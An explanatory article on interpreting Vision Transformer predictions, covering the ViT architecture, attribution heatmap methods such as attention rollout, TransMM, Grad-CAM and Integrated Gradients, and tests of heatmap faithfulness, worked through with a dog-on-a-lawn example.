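# Finding which internal features drive a Vision Transformer's prediction

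## How a Vision Transformer reaches a prediction, and what there is to explain

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and processing them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design and showed that, with enough training images, it could match or beat convolutional networks, then the dominant type in computer vision. A ViT outputs a score for each class it was trained to recognize, but no explanation of those scores. However, researchers can inspect all its internal numbers and change them to see how the scores are affected.

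A Vision Transformer might give "dog" its highest score for a photograph of a dog on a lawn with a watermark in one corner. The fur or the shape of the face could have raised that score. So could the grass, if dogs in the training photographs often stood on grass, or the watermark, if the agency that uses it supplied many of the dog photographs. The prediction is correct in every case, so it doesn't show which of these features raised the score.

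### From pixels to a logit

ViT-B/16 is the "Base" size of the model, with 12 layers, 86 million parameters and patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At the original training resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, the photograph yields a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector that also has 768 entries (a coincidence of this size; ViT-Large uses 1,024). The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid, to produce a patch token. It also puts a class token at the front of the sequence, a vector that belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. The first layer therefore receives 197 tokens.

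Each layer has two steps. In the attention step every token collects information from the others. The layer has 12 attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. The weight with which token i draws from token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (query of i · key of j) / √64

The softmax makes the weights in each row positive, with a sum of one. Each head produces a 197 by 197 table of these weights, called an attention map, and the model produces 144 attention maps per image. For each token, the head then multiplies the value vectors by the weights in that token's row and adds them up. A linear layer combines the results of the 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers per token.

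The other step is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which treats each token separately. It expands the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it back to 768. Before each step the network applies LayerNorm, which brings a vector's entries to a standard mean and spread. With z for a token's vector, a layer computes

z′ = z + Attention(LayerNorm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LayerNorm(z′))

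where the attention term also depends on all the other tokens. The plus signs matter for everything that follows. Neither step overwrites the vector; each adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream, which Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, describe as a "communication channel" that every module reads from and writes to. After 12 layers the class token's vector is its starting value plus 24 additions.

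At the end, the network applies LayerNorm once more to the class token and ignores the 196 patch tokens. In a model fine-tuned for a task with Dosovitskiy and colleagues' recipe, the last part is a single linear layer, which multiplies the class token's vector by one set of weights per class. The result for "dog" is the dog logit, and a softmax over all the logits gives probabilities. The image half of CLIP, a family of models that learn to match pictures with text, has no fixed list of classes. It projects the class token into a space shared with text, and the score is the cosine similarity between the image vector and the vector for a phrase such as "a dog" (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025, *From What to How*).

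The choice of score affects the explanation. If the grass raises the "dog" logit by 1 and the "sheep" logit by 2, it counts in favour of "dog" when the score is the "dog" logit, but against it when the score is the "dog" logit minus the "sheep" logit. Kim and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the mean logit over all classes from the logit they want to explain.

### Where the evidence lies, and what the model used

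The class token starts out with no information about the image, and the MLP never mixes tokens, so everything the class token holds about the dog came through attention. Painting the class token's 196 patch weights from an attention map over the photograph still gives only a partial explanation, because it leaves out the values that the weights multiply and all the other layers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) calls this reduction "myopic". Better heatmaps exist, but even a perfect one shows only where in the image the evidence lies, not what property of those patches the model used.

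In the dog photograph, the location of a bright patch doesn't identify the feature behind it. Fur and face shape occupy the same patches, so a bright patch over the muzzle could reflect either. The watermark lies on the grass, so a bright corner could reflect either the watermark or the grass. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, distinguished where the important pixels are from which features the model detects there. They argued that a heatmap superimposes many internal processes that happen to involve the same pixels. When they split the heatmap for one of their own dog pictures by internal channel, they found that the channel for fur contributed more to "dog" than the one for eyes, which the single heatmap had hidden.

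In another of their cases, a convolutional network classified a picture as "safe" (the metal box), and the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band containing a watermark. The heatmap could not show which feature the model had used there or whether that feature had decided the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues found that the channels behind the band respond to thin white strokes in general, rather than watermarks specifically. On other images, the model used one of these channels for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. After setting the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another, they concluded that the watermark had helped the prediction but had not decided it.

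Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in a ViT's lowest layers already draw on most of the image, so a patch token soon carries information from other patches too. The patch with the strongest internal response therefore need not contain the cause of that response, as Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. For example, one feature in a CLIP model seemed to detect open mouths, but its response also depended on eyes and a nose being present.

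### Measuring influence

Ablation tests whether a part of the network matters by removing it and running the model again. The part may be a single number, an attention head or a whole token, and removing it means setting it to zero or to its average over many images. Activation patching instead replaces the part's value with the value it had on a different input. If the original image shows a dog on a lawn, the other input might be a photograph of the same lawn without the dog.

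Reruns add up. At a single layer the residual stream of ViT-B/16 holds 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers, and testing each would take as many runs. The cheap alternative uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all activations at once. If y is the output and a the activation, Dreyer and colleagues write the estimate as

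y(a) − y(0) ≈ a × ∂y/∂a

that is, activation times gradient. It assumes that the output would go on changing at its present rate all the way down to a = 0. Four worked cases, using three toy functions, show when that works.

| Output | Activation | Drop when a is set to 0 | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2a | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 × 2 = 3 |
| y = min(1, a) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
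| y = min(1, a) | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 × 0 = 0 |
| y = a² | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 |

The estimate is exact for a straight line through zero, but it fails for the function in the third row. That function rises until a reaches 1 and is flat from there on, so at a = 1.5 the gradient and the estimate are both zero, although removing a would change the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used the same function, in another notation, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue that plain gradients can miss a cause entirely. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over the path from the reference value to the actual one. Here the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 2/3, and multiplying it by the change in a, 1.5, gives the correct answer of 1. The method requires many gradient computations instead of one.

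Transformers do have flat regions of this kind. *AtP* (2024) traces false negatives to the attention softmax, because once one token has nearly all the weight, small changes to a query or key barely change the softmax output. In language models, *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that the main error in the gradient estimate of activation patching comes from non-linear behaviour in the layers after the patched component, so inspecting the component itself won't reveal the error.

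The size of the error varies a good deal. On a language model, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relation between estimated and real patching effects (R² = 0.27), with the estimates about twice as large as the real effects. For one robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation. Neither figure carries over to an image classifier, but Kim and colleagues report that ViTs also have noisy gradients, which they had to correct for before their estimates became reliable. It is sensible to use activation times gradient to screen thousands of candidates and then ablate the few that score highest.

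The result of an ablation also depends on what value replaces the activation. Suppose y = 2a, where a is 1.5 for this image and averages 1 over the dataset. Setting a to zero lowers y by 3, while setting it to the average lowers y by 1. The first drop measures the activation's whole contribution, and the second measures the contribution of its difference from the average. If the activation is never zero in normal use, part of the drop in the logit from setting it to zero comes from giving the later layers unusual input.

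Causes can also interact. Suppose fur and face shape each contribute an activation of 1 and the output is min(1, fur + face). Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough, but removing both reduces the output to 0. If the output is min(fur, face) instead, removing either one reduces it to 0, so the two effects add up to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a case like this second one, in which two reasonable methods divide the credit differently. One gives it all to the smaller input, and the other gives half to each. They call the preference between the methods somewhat subjective. It seems, then, that there is sometimes no single answer to how much of the logit is due to fur, although the effect of removing fur is well defined once the replacement value is fixed.

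### Features and polysemantic neurons

So far, the "something" to remove could be any number in the network. To test the fur, one has to know which numbers represent fur, and they are rarely all in one place. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the natural unit is a feature, which they define as a direction in a layer's activations, or a particular combination of neurons. A neuron is one entry of the activation vector. Researchers use the word "feature" loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, entries of a learned dictionary and nodes of a circuit among its meanings. From here on, a feature is a direction that represents some property of the input, whether or not people have a word for that property, and its activation is how strongly the feature is present in a given image.

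A made-up layer with two neurons shows why the difference between neurons and directions matters. Suppose each unit of fur raises both neurons by 1, and each unit of grass raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. A photograph with 2 units of fur and 1 of grass then produces activations of 3 and 1. The first neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated properties, in this case fur and grass. Finding that it matters for "dog" would therefore not show whether fur or grass drove the prediction. Each of the two directions, however, measures only one property. Half the sum of the activations is the amount of fur, (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, and half the difference is the amount of grass, (3 − 1) / 2 = 1.

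Olah and colleagues found a polysemantic neuron in a convolutional network, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. According to Kim and colleagues, ViTs are more polysemantic than convolutional networks. Polysemanticity probably arises because a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap and no simple sum or difference recovers them. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few features, are the usual tool for separating them.

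Finding a fur feature in the activations does not prove that it raised the "dog" logit. Earlier research used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a layer's activations, to find many kinds of information in networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of such information. For example, the network may represent the grass well without using it to predict "dog".

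### Why a convincing explanation may be wrong

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what changes the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. In the dog photograph, a heatmap centred on the dog's face is plausible because a person would look there, and it would be just as plausible if the logit depended on the watermark. In that case, a faithful map would highlight the watermark in a corner of the lawn, and many viewers would mistake this for a fault in the method.

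Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human approval cannot test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights would reflect its reasoning.

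Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the picture, and asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had influenced a prediction. Participants who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps were right 53.7% of the time when the border had influenced the prediction and 49.7% when it had not, about the same as guessing. They also reported the highest confidence of any group, around 77%. With explanations that showed the concepts involved as well as their location, accuracy rose to 89.1% and 72.6%, though participants found these explanations less clear. The results don't show whether the heatmaps were unfaithful or just hard to read, but they do show that people's confidence in their reading of an explanation is not a reliable guide to whether they are right.

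Jacovi and Goldberg also advise asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful at all, because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample will always turn up. The degree of faithfulness still has to be measured through indirect tests, such as deleting parts of the image, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests can lead to different conclusions.

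### The order of work

For the dog photograph, a researcher first makes a heatmap, which takes little compute and narrows the search to some of the 196 patches. They then delete the patches it ranks highest and check whether the logit falls, because a bad heatmap would misdirect every later step. Next, they divide the logit among layers, attention heads and tokens to find which part of the network to examine, extract features there, and score each one for its contribution to "dog". The features are numbered directions without names, so the researcher has to work out what each high-scoring one responds to, and a name such as "fur" is still a guess at this stage. Finally, they weaken the supposed fur feature, run the model again, and compare the change in the logit with the change from weakening the grass or watermark feature.

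## Computing a heatmap from attention and gradients

A patch heatmap for ViT-B/16 is a 14 by 14 grid of 196 scores, enlarged to the size of the photograph. Early methods compute these scores from the attention maps alone. Later methods also use the gradient of a chosen logit, so the map for "dog" can differ from the map for "sheep". Some of these trace the gradient back to the pixels.

### Raw attention and rollout

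The simplest heatmap, raw attention, averages the 12 attention maps of the last layer and takes the class token's row, excluding that token's attention to itself. This leaves out the other 11 layers, and by the last layer a patch token also holds information from elsewhere in the image. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a text model. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. The class token's raw attention had a rank correlation with these changes of only 0.29 in the last layer and −0.11 in the third.

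Their alternative, attention rollout, traces the weights back through every layer. For each layer l, average the heads' attention maps into one table A_l and mix it with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

Â_l = 0.5 A_l + 0.5 I

Then multiply the tables together, with the last layer on the left, and take the class token's row of the result:

rollout = Â_12 × Â_11 × … × Â_1

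The identity matrix represents what the residual stream carries over from the previous layer. Multiplying the layers' matrices treats each weight as the share of information passed on. If the class token's weight on patch token 80 is 0.3 in layer 12, and token 80's weight on token 15 is 0.2 in layer 11, that path contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Matrix multiplication sums the contributions of all such paths.

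In the text model, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. It helped much less in a model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, where the correlation with input gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest possible flow between two tokens. It did about as well as rollout, but the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. By their formulas, attention flow would take on the order of 200 billion steps for a ViT-B/16 image, compared with half a million for rollout.

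Rollout makes strong assumptions. It gives equal weight to a token's old content and what the token has just gathered through attention, regardless of the two vectors' sizes. It also weights every head equally and ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what the rollout table encodes, not for how the token vectors actually change. Still, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout as a more direct readout of the model than gradient methods, because attention maps are part of how the model routes information.

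The more serious limitation for explaining a prediction is that rollout gives the same map for every class. Its formula uses only attention weights, which the model computes before its final linear layer produces the logits. For the same reason, rollout can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, as Chefer and colleagues point out. A patch of lawn that lowers the "dog" logit can be as bright on the map as a patch of fur that raises it.

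### Relevance propagation

In 2020, Chefer and colleagues made the map class-specific by building on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that works backward from the output. LRP gives the chosen class a relevance of 1 and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25.

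This works well when all contributions are positive, but in a transformer, positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel. Suppose a token's old vector contributes 101 to some value and the attention step adds −100. The sum is 1, so the proportional shares are 101 and −100. These add up to 1, but such shares can grow very large over many layers. Chefer and colleagues rescale them by their absolute size, which here gives 101/201 ≈ 0.502 and 100/201 ≈ 0.498. The same rescaling preserves the total where the model multiplies attention weights by values, which LRP's basic rule does not. In linear layers, they keep only the positive contributions.

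The result is a relevance for every attention weight. Call the table of these relevances in one layer S, and let G be the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the same weights. Each layer then has the table

I + mean over heads of (G ⊙ S)⁺

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. Multiplying the layers' tables as in rollout gives the final map. It depends on the class because both G and S do.

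### TransMM and a layer worked by hand

A few months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, found that they could do without LRP. Their simpler method, now usually called TransMM, puts the attention weights themselves in place of S. It starts with R = I and updates R once per layer, from the first layer to the last:

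Ā = mean over heads of (G ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + Ā × R

To compute the heatmap, one runs the image through the model, backpropagates from the chosen logit, applies the update 12 times and takes the class token's row of R. The code only has to record the attention maps and their gradients, whereas LRP needs a separate rule for each type of layer. G ⊙ A is activation times gradient, with attention weights as the activations, and it estimates how much the logit would fall if one token stopped attending to another.

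Consider one layer with one head, in which the class token can draw on itself and two patches.

| Class token's row | Itself | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Gradient G | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Rollout: 0.5 A + 0.5 I | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| G ⊙ A | 0 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| TransMM: I + (G ⊙ A)⁺ | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Rollout gives patch 1 three times the score of patch 2 because the class token attends to it three times as much. TransMM scores patch 1 at 0 because more attention to it would lower the logit, which makes the product of attention and gradient negative, and the formula sets negative products to zero. If the gradients for "sheep" were (0, 0.5, −0.2), TransMM would score patch 1 at 0.3 and patch 2 at 0, while rollout's scores would stay the same.

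Because TransMM sets negative products to zero, patch 1, which counts against the class, gets the same score as a patch with no influence. TransMM does this before it averages over heads, so if one head has a product of 0.2 and another has −0.2, their average is 0.1, although by the same estimate the two effects cancel.

Adding a second layer to the example illustrates the effect of multiplying by R. Suppose that in an earlier layer, patch 2 attended to patch 1 with a positive product of 0.5, and every other product was zero. After both layers, the class token's row is (1, 0.1, 0.2). Patch 1 now scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 because some of the information the class token took from patch 2 had come from patch 1.

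The original Ā in TransMM contains no identity matrix. Some later accounts add one, although the "R +" in the update already has that effect, so the identity is counted twice. With a single layer this leaves the patch scores unchanged, but with several layers it gives too little weight to indirect paths. In the example, the row becomes (4, 0.1, 0.4), so patch 1 has a quarter of patch 2's score instead of half.

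### What the 2021 tests found

To compare the methods on ViT-Base, Chefer and colleagues masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images, in the order given by each heatmap, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. With a good heatmap, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are masked first and slowly when they are masked last. They also measured how well the heatmap's bright region matched the object's outline by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered together.

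| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Overlap with object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM (their version) | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Relevance propagation | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| TransMM | 17.32 | 54.61 | – |

TransMM closely matched relevance propagation, which was the argument for dropping the latter. Rollout was not far behind on the masking tests, even though it ignores the class. Most of the useful signal seems to come from the later layers. When Chefer and colleagues applied relevance propagation to the last layer alone, the first score rose only from 17.03 to 18.01, while using only a layer near the input gave 27.33.

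The overlap column should count for less here, since a map scores well for covering the dog even if the model used the watermark. Chefer and colleagues tested TransMM on segmentation with DETR, an object detector. TransMM reached an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for an adapted version of relevance propagation and 0.1 for rollout. They had to lower the required overlap from the usual 0.5 to 0.2 because the other methods did little better than chance at the stricter setting.

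### Grad-CAM is several methods

Grad-CAM is older than ViTs and is still widely used on them. In a convolutional network, a layer's output is a stack of small images, called channels. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight and adds up the weighted channels:

weight of channel k = average over positions of ∂y/∂(channel k)

map = (sum over k of weight × channel k)⁺

A ViT has no such channels, so anyone applying the method must choose a substitute. A common choice is to treat each of the 768 entries of the patch tokens as a channel and lay the tokens out on the grid. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places in every layer that could supply the channels, including the attention maps, the heads' outputs and the MLP's output. The weights can come from the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token, and when there are several heads, negative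 values can be removed before or after summing them. By their count, these options give well over 100 plausible "Grad-CAM" maps for one image across the 12 layers of one ViT-B/16.

Among many such maps computed for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, some were brightest on the dog, while others highlighted the surroundings or looked almost like negatives of the first group. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank when the weights came from patch tokens, because the classifier does not use the patch tokens that leave that layer. Maps from middle layers often looked more convincing, so researchers may be tempted to try several layers and publish the best-looking map.

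Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close variant to ViTs. Of these, 101 cited only work on convolutional networks and 13 cited no source for the method. Only 26 justified their version or explicitly relied on earlier work that had adapted Grad-CAM to ViTs. Readers therefore can't reproduce a heatmap labelled "Grad-CAM" unless the paper also specifies the layer, the channels and the source of the weights.

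A poor result for one version of Grad-CAM is weak evidence about another. Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the class token's row in the last attention layer, with the heads as channels, and it did poorly. In a deletion test on ViT-B by Jo, Jang and Park (2026, *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*), Grad-CAM did better than relevance propagation, scoring 0.248 against 0.309, where lower is better. The two studies also used different images and procedures.

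### Integrated gradients, AttnLRP and the repair of gradients

Methods that follow gradients back to the input don't need attention maps, and they can score individual pixels. The plainest multiplies each pixel value by its gradient. For whole images, Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from a reference image x₀, often all zeros, to the real image x:

score = (x − x₀) ⊙ average gradient along the path

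In theory, the scores add up exactly to the change in the output between the two images. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) tested this on seven models with the usual 50 steps and found that the sum was off by 6.2 on average. It also proves that no fixed number of steps can guarantee a small error. In its deletion test on ViT-B, Integrated Gradients did no better than the single-gradient version, scoring 36.6 against 37.0. Higher is better in this test, and a random order scores 26.9.

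They trace the poor performance of gradients to operations that multiply or divide two quantities that both depend on the input. Activation times gradient gave twice the true drop for y = a² because it counts both factors of a × a in full. With division, the contributions cancel instead. For example, LayerNorm turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Because scaling the input doesn't change the output, input times gradient sums to zero, however much the output matters to the logit.

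LibraGrad corrects only the backward pass and leaves the model's prediction unchanged. It treats LayerNorm's divisor, the attention weights and the gating part of the activation function as constants. Where a model multiplies two parallel branches, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each. The result behaves like a linear function around the given image, and the contributions, including those of the bias terms, add up exactly to the output.

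The repair helped most with FullGrad+, a general method that adds up input times gradient at every layer, together with the bias terms. Its average deletion score on ViT-B over four datasets rose from 48.1 to 62.8. The score of TransMM, which Mehri and colleagues list as "GenAtt", rose only from 53.4 to 55.2. In EVA2-S, another ViT, most of the gain depended on the LayerNorm repair. FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with all the repairs, 49.9 without the LayerNorm repair, and 48.0 with no repairs. Mehri and colleagues call the improvement universal, but their tables contain exceptions. On X-ray images, for example, the score of plain input times gradient fell from 25.5 to 21.6.

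Holding the attention weights constant also means that the repaired gradient omits any effect a patch has on the prediction by changing where other tokens attend. If the watermark's main effect were to make the class token attend more to the dog's face, the map would attribute that effect to the face. In the EVA2-S test, holding the weights constant still improved the score, from 65.2 to 71.7.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues published in 2024, arrives at something similar from the side of LRP. Early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLPs, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). AttnLRP adds rules for the softmax and for the other non-linear operations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives an efficient form of it:

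relevance = x ⊙ modified gradient

This takes a single backward pass, with changes only at the non-linear functions, attention and normalization.

TokenTM (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to TransMM, but it also tracks how projections, residual connections and MLPs transform the tokens. Ali, Raza and colleagues (2026) note in *FocusViT* that this takes extra computation. In Mehri and colleagues' tests on ViT-B, TokenTM scored 52.0, TransMM 53.4 and AttnLRP 40.6.

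### What the 2026 methods change

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) produces pixel maps with less noise and fewer grid-like artifacts. It expresses each layer as a matrix applied to the layer's input, where the matrix depends on that input. The gradient then has two parts, one from the matrix and one from the way the matrix changes. DAVE keeps only the first, treating attention weights, gates and LayerNorm's divisor as constants, much as LibraGrad does. It then rotates the image by up to 20 degrees, adds a little noise, computes the map, rotates it back and averages over 50 such samples. The averaging blurs out patterns fixed to the patch grid and keeps those that move with the pictured object.

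On DeiT-III, a ViT with a different training recipe, the highest-scoring location fell inside the object 65.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for AttnLRP, the best of the other methods. On the standard ViT-B the lead was only 1.8 points (60.2% to 58.4%), and relevance propagation placed a larger share of its total score inside the object's bounding box (80.8% to 78.6%). The comparison left out LibraGrad, so it is unclear how much the averaging adds to the repaired gradient.

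Decision-Aware Attention Propagation adds class information to rollout. Jo and colleagues first compute a Grad-CAM map and rescale it so that the weakest patch has a weight of 0 and the strongest 1. In every layer, they add the identity matrix to the attention map, multiply each entry by the weights of both tokens, and rescale each row to sum to 1. In the worked example, if patch 1 has a weight of 0 and patch 2 a weight of 1, the class token's row (1.2, 0.6, 0.2) becomes (1.2, 0, 0.2) and then about (0.86, 0, 0.14). The receiving token's weight multiplies its whole row, so rescaling cancels it, and only the weight of the token that supplies the information affects the result.

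On ViT-B, weighting rollout with Grad-CAM lowered its deletion score from 0.397 to 0.249 (lower is better), but the Grad-CAM map that supplied the weights scored 0.248 by itself. On the smallest model, ViT-Tiny, the new method did worse than plain rollout, at 0.200 against 0.187. Jo and colleagues also tried running plain rollout and multiplying by the Grad-CAM weights only at the end. With the 10% of patches that this simpler map ranked highest, ViT-B kept 62.9% of its original confidence, compared with 63.3% for the full method. Most of the gain over rollout seems to come from Grad-CAM, although the full method gives more consistent maps from layer to layer.

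FocusViT starts from (G ⊙ A)⁺, like TransMM, but gives more weight to heads with larger gradients. It then adds the layers' maps instead of multiplying them, and skips the early layers. Ali and colleagues choose the cut-off by its deletion or insertion score on a validation set. Adding prevents the signal from shrinking over many layers, but it drops indirect paths, so patch 1 in the two-layer example would go back to zero. The published formula uses the gradient of the loss. A classification loss falls when the correct logit rises, so implementations should use the logit's gradient or reverse the sign.

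Ali and colleagues tested FocusViT on five datasets against methods including relevance propagation, rollout and Grad-CAM, but not TransMM, AttnLRP or TokenTM. FocusViT had the highest correlation between patch scores and changes in the output, but the correlations were tiny, between 0.03 and 0.16. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) presents another approach, which corrects TransMM with features from a sparse autoencoder.

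### Choosing a method

| Method | Class-specific | Resolution | Cost of one map | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | No | Patch | One forward pass | Values, MLPs and all other layers |
| Rollout | No | Patch | One forward pass | Values, MLPs, differences between heads |
| Relevance propagation | Yes | Patch | One backward pass, special rules for every layer type | Evidence against the class |
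| TransMM | Yes | Patch | One backward pass | Evidence against the class; values and MLPs except through the gradient |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Patch | One backward pass | How information reached the chosen layer |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Pixel | About 50 backward passes | No part of the network, but depends on the reference image |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Pixel | One modified backward pass | No layer type, but depends on its rules |
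| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | Yes | Patch | One modified backward pass | Effects on where tokens attend |
| DAVE | Yes | Pixel | About 50 modified backward passes | Effects on where tokens attend, except through averaging |
| Decision-Aware Attention Propagation | Yes | Patch | One backward pass plus rollout | Values and MLPs except through Grad-CAM |
| FocusViT | Yes | Patch | About 12% more time than rollout | Early layers, indirect paths, evidence against the class |

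Raw attention and rollout are useful mainly as baselines for explaining why the model chose "dog". However, methods that include the class in their formula can still produce similar maps for different classes. Jo and colleagues compared each method's maps for the predicted class and the runner-up, using a score that is 0 when both maps rank the patches identically. On ViT-B, relevance propagation scored 0.027 and Grad-CAM 0.262. It therefore helps to make both the "dog" and "sheep" maps for the photograph being studied. If they are nearly the same, they show what matters for the image in general but give little information about why the model chose "dog" over "sheep".

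A patch-level heatmap is enough for choosing which tokens to examine later, since tokens correspond to patches. Pixel-level maps help when the suspected cause is smaller than a patch, such as the thin strokes of a watermark, but their fine detail can mislead because noise and traces of the patch grid also appear at that scale. Activation patching can also produce a heatmap, but it requires a separate run for each patch or group of patches.

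No ranking of the methods holds for all models. In Mehri and colleagues' deletion test, AttnLRP beat TransMM on EVA2-S (63.5 to 40.7) but lost to it on FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts different patch sizes (21.8 to 53.0). Jo and colleagues found relevance propagation better than rollout on ViT-B but worse on ViT-L. Some methods also can't be used on some models. For example, TransMM reads the class token's row, and SigLIP has no class token.

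For an ordinary ViT-B with a class token, TransMM is a sensible first choice because it takes little compute, is simple to implement and consistently scored higher than rollout in these tests on that model. FullGrad+ with LibraGrad scored higher still, and it makes a good second map because it doesn't rely on attention maps to combine the layers. If the two maps disagree about a patch, such as the corner with the watermark, that patch should be among the first to test by deletion.

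## Testing a heatmap, and what a good one leaves unknown

A heatmap of the dog photograph implies that covering a bright patch will lower the "dog" logit more than covering a dark one. A researcher can check this by covering patches and running the model again. Pixel flipping, faithfulness correlation and SaCo each turn the results into a score, without anyone having to judge which patches the model should have used.

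### Three tests on patches

In pixel flipping, the researcher covers the patches in order of their scores, starting with the highest, and records the model's output after each step. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines the result as the area under the curve of these outputs. If p(k) is the probability of "dog" with the top k patches covered, the area is roughly the average of p(1), p(2), …, p(196). As in Chefer and colleagues' masking tests, a small area is good when the highest-ranked patches are covered first, and a large area is good when the lowest-ranked are covered first. The insertion test instead starts from a blank image and uncovers the highest-ranked patches first. Changing one patch at a time takes 196 runs per image. A replication study on ViTs, *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), saves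 time by masking pixels in steps of 10%.

The recorded output should match the question. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), most existing metrics test answers to "Why Husky?" and neglect "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". Someone who wants to know why the model scored "dog" above "sheep" should record the difference between those two logits.

Faithfulness correlation, which *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) introduced in its present form, uses random sets of patches instead of a ranking. The researcher draws a set S of fixed size, covers it, and notes both the drop in the output y and the sum of the heatmap's scores in S. After many draws,

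faithfulness correlation = correlation between [y(image) − y(image with S covered)] and [sum of scores in S]

The result lies between −1 and 1 and depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 random sets, each with about 5% of the input values. For ViT-B/16, that would be 10 of the 196 patches. There are about 18 quadrillion such sets, so 100 draws give a rough estimate at best.

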